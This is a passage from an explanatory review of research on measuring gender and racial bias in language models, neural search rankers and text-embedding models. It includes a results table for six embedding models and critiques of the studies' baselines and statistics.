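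Scores for individual types of bias varied more. Those for physical appearance stereotypes, which are based on only 72 pairs, ranged over 19 points from seed to seed. Changes to the data also had inconsistent effects. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores on the two benchmarks in opposite directions.

#### Does later training change the bias?

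Yahia and colleagues conclude that later training largely preserves bias, while the two studies of generated text found large changes. Yahia and colleagues measured the probability of fixed sentences, and the other researchers counted the men and women that the models wrote about. Both findings can be right, because a model can write about more women and still assign high probability to the same stereotyped sentences.

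Scores for some categories on CrowS-Pairs also changed while the total stayed stable. Between the end of pre-training and the final version of the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score for race fell from 59% to 56%, while the score for nationality rose from 53% to 58%. These changes are small compared with the 46 points in Thaler and colleagues' results for business and finance, but they put nationality ahead of race.

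### Neural search and keyword search

Search allows another kind of comparison, because different methods can rank the same documents. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, compared six neural models with BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. The neural models reordered the passages that BM25 had found in a collection of 8.8 million. The 1,765 queries, such as one asking for the meaning of "resurrect", did not refer to gender.

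The simplest bias measure is the share of top results that contain a male word minus the share that contain a female word. For the top five results, it was 3.0 percentage points for BM25 and 5.9 for BERT-Base, one of two models built on the language model BERT. For the top 30, the two systems were closer, at 4.1 and 5.5 points. Other versions count the gendered words or give more weight to higher positions. The neural models were more male-biased than BM25 in all but a few of the 96 comparisons, though all the comparisons use the same six models and the same queries.

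Some of the extra bias may come from text outside the collection. The four models without BERT could start from random word vectors or pretrained GloVe vectors. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the GloVe vectors increased the bias or left it unchanged.

Rekabsaz and Schedl point out that their measures ignore the balance of male and female words in the collection. The measures can therefore compare methods with each other, but not with the collection. The neural models gave more male-biased results than BM25, but BM25's own results may have been either more male-biased than the collection or less.

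A model could also score as more biased because it is better at finding relevant passages. BERT-Base ranked relevant passages much higher than BM25 did, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.34 against 0.19. If the best answers to these queries contain more male words, a model that finds them will get a higher bias score. Applying the bias measure to the passages that human judges marked as relevant would test this.

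The choice of queries is another weakness. The researchers started from the queries with the most gendered results under any of the seven methods, then removed those that referred to gender. Six of the seven methods were neural, so the set may contain too many queries for which neural models give extreme results, in either direction.

*Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (2021) then introduced a way to reduce bias in BERT-based search. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024) introduced another measure of bias in ranked results.

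### Racial terms and job titles in text-embedding models

Many newer search systems use a text-embedding model to turn each passage into one vector, then rank passages by their vectors' cosine similarity to the query's vector. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) tested six of these models on invented crime reports. Each of the 50 reports had five versions, four describing the person involved as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic and one not mentioning race. For queries such as "Who assaulted someone?", the test ranked all versions of the reports of the matching type, with 100 texts for violent crime and 100 for property crime.

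The table shows two results for each model, averaged over violent and property crime. The similarity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average similarity among the five versions. The rank shift is the number of places in the ranking between a version with a racial term and the same report without one.

| Model | Similarity gap | Rank shift |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
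| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |

The model ada-002 had the smallest similarity gap but the largest rank shift. Its similarity scores probably lie very close together, so a tiny difference is enough to move a report past several others in the ranking. Which of OpenAI's two models looks less biased therefore depends on whether one compares scores or ranks.

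The rank shift also needs a baseline, because five versions of a report can't share one position. If the five ranked next to each other in random order, the versions with a racial term would be two places away from the version without one, on average. The shift of 1.82 for text-embedding-3-small is below that, so it isn't evidence that race affects the ranking. The shifts of six or seven places are harder to dismiss, but they are absolute values, so they don't show whether a racial term moved a report up or down.

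Across the six models, "Black", "Asian" and "Hispanic" lowered a report's similarity to the query, while "White" made no significant difference. This suggests that the effect doesn't come merely from adding a word. But the largest effect was only 0.07 standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The significance tests also treat 960 comparisons for each type of crime as independent, although they come from 20 reports, eight queries and six models. Dutta argues that small effects could still matter in police work, where investigators may read only the first few results of hundreds of searches a day.

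Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar sensitivity to gender in German job titles. They used embeddings to match titles to official occupation codes, and compared male and female forms such as "Autor" and "Autorin" (author). Changing the gender changed the list of five suggested codes for 54% to 82% of the titles, depending on the model. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. The GPT model was up to 18 percentage points more accurate on the female forms. Three other models had gaps of less than 10 points, sometimes with higher accuracy on the male forms and sometimes on the female forms, which may be sampling noise.

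Both studies show that a racial term or a gendered ending affects the results, which is bias in the sense of a measured association. Neither can show amplification, because neither measures the same association in the training data. Dutta's baseline is the report without a racial term, which doesn't show how often racial terms and crimes appear together in the training text. Dutta suggests that racial terms appear more often with property crime, where the effect was larger, but without counts this is a guess.

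It isn't clear what effect to expect from the training data. If the text often linked Black people with crime, one might expect the word "Black" to raise a report's similarity to a query about crime, but it lowered the similarity. Finding out whether the models strengthened, weakened or reversed an association would require counting these words in the training data, and probably only OpenAI and Cohere could do that for their models.
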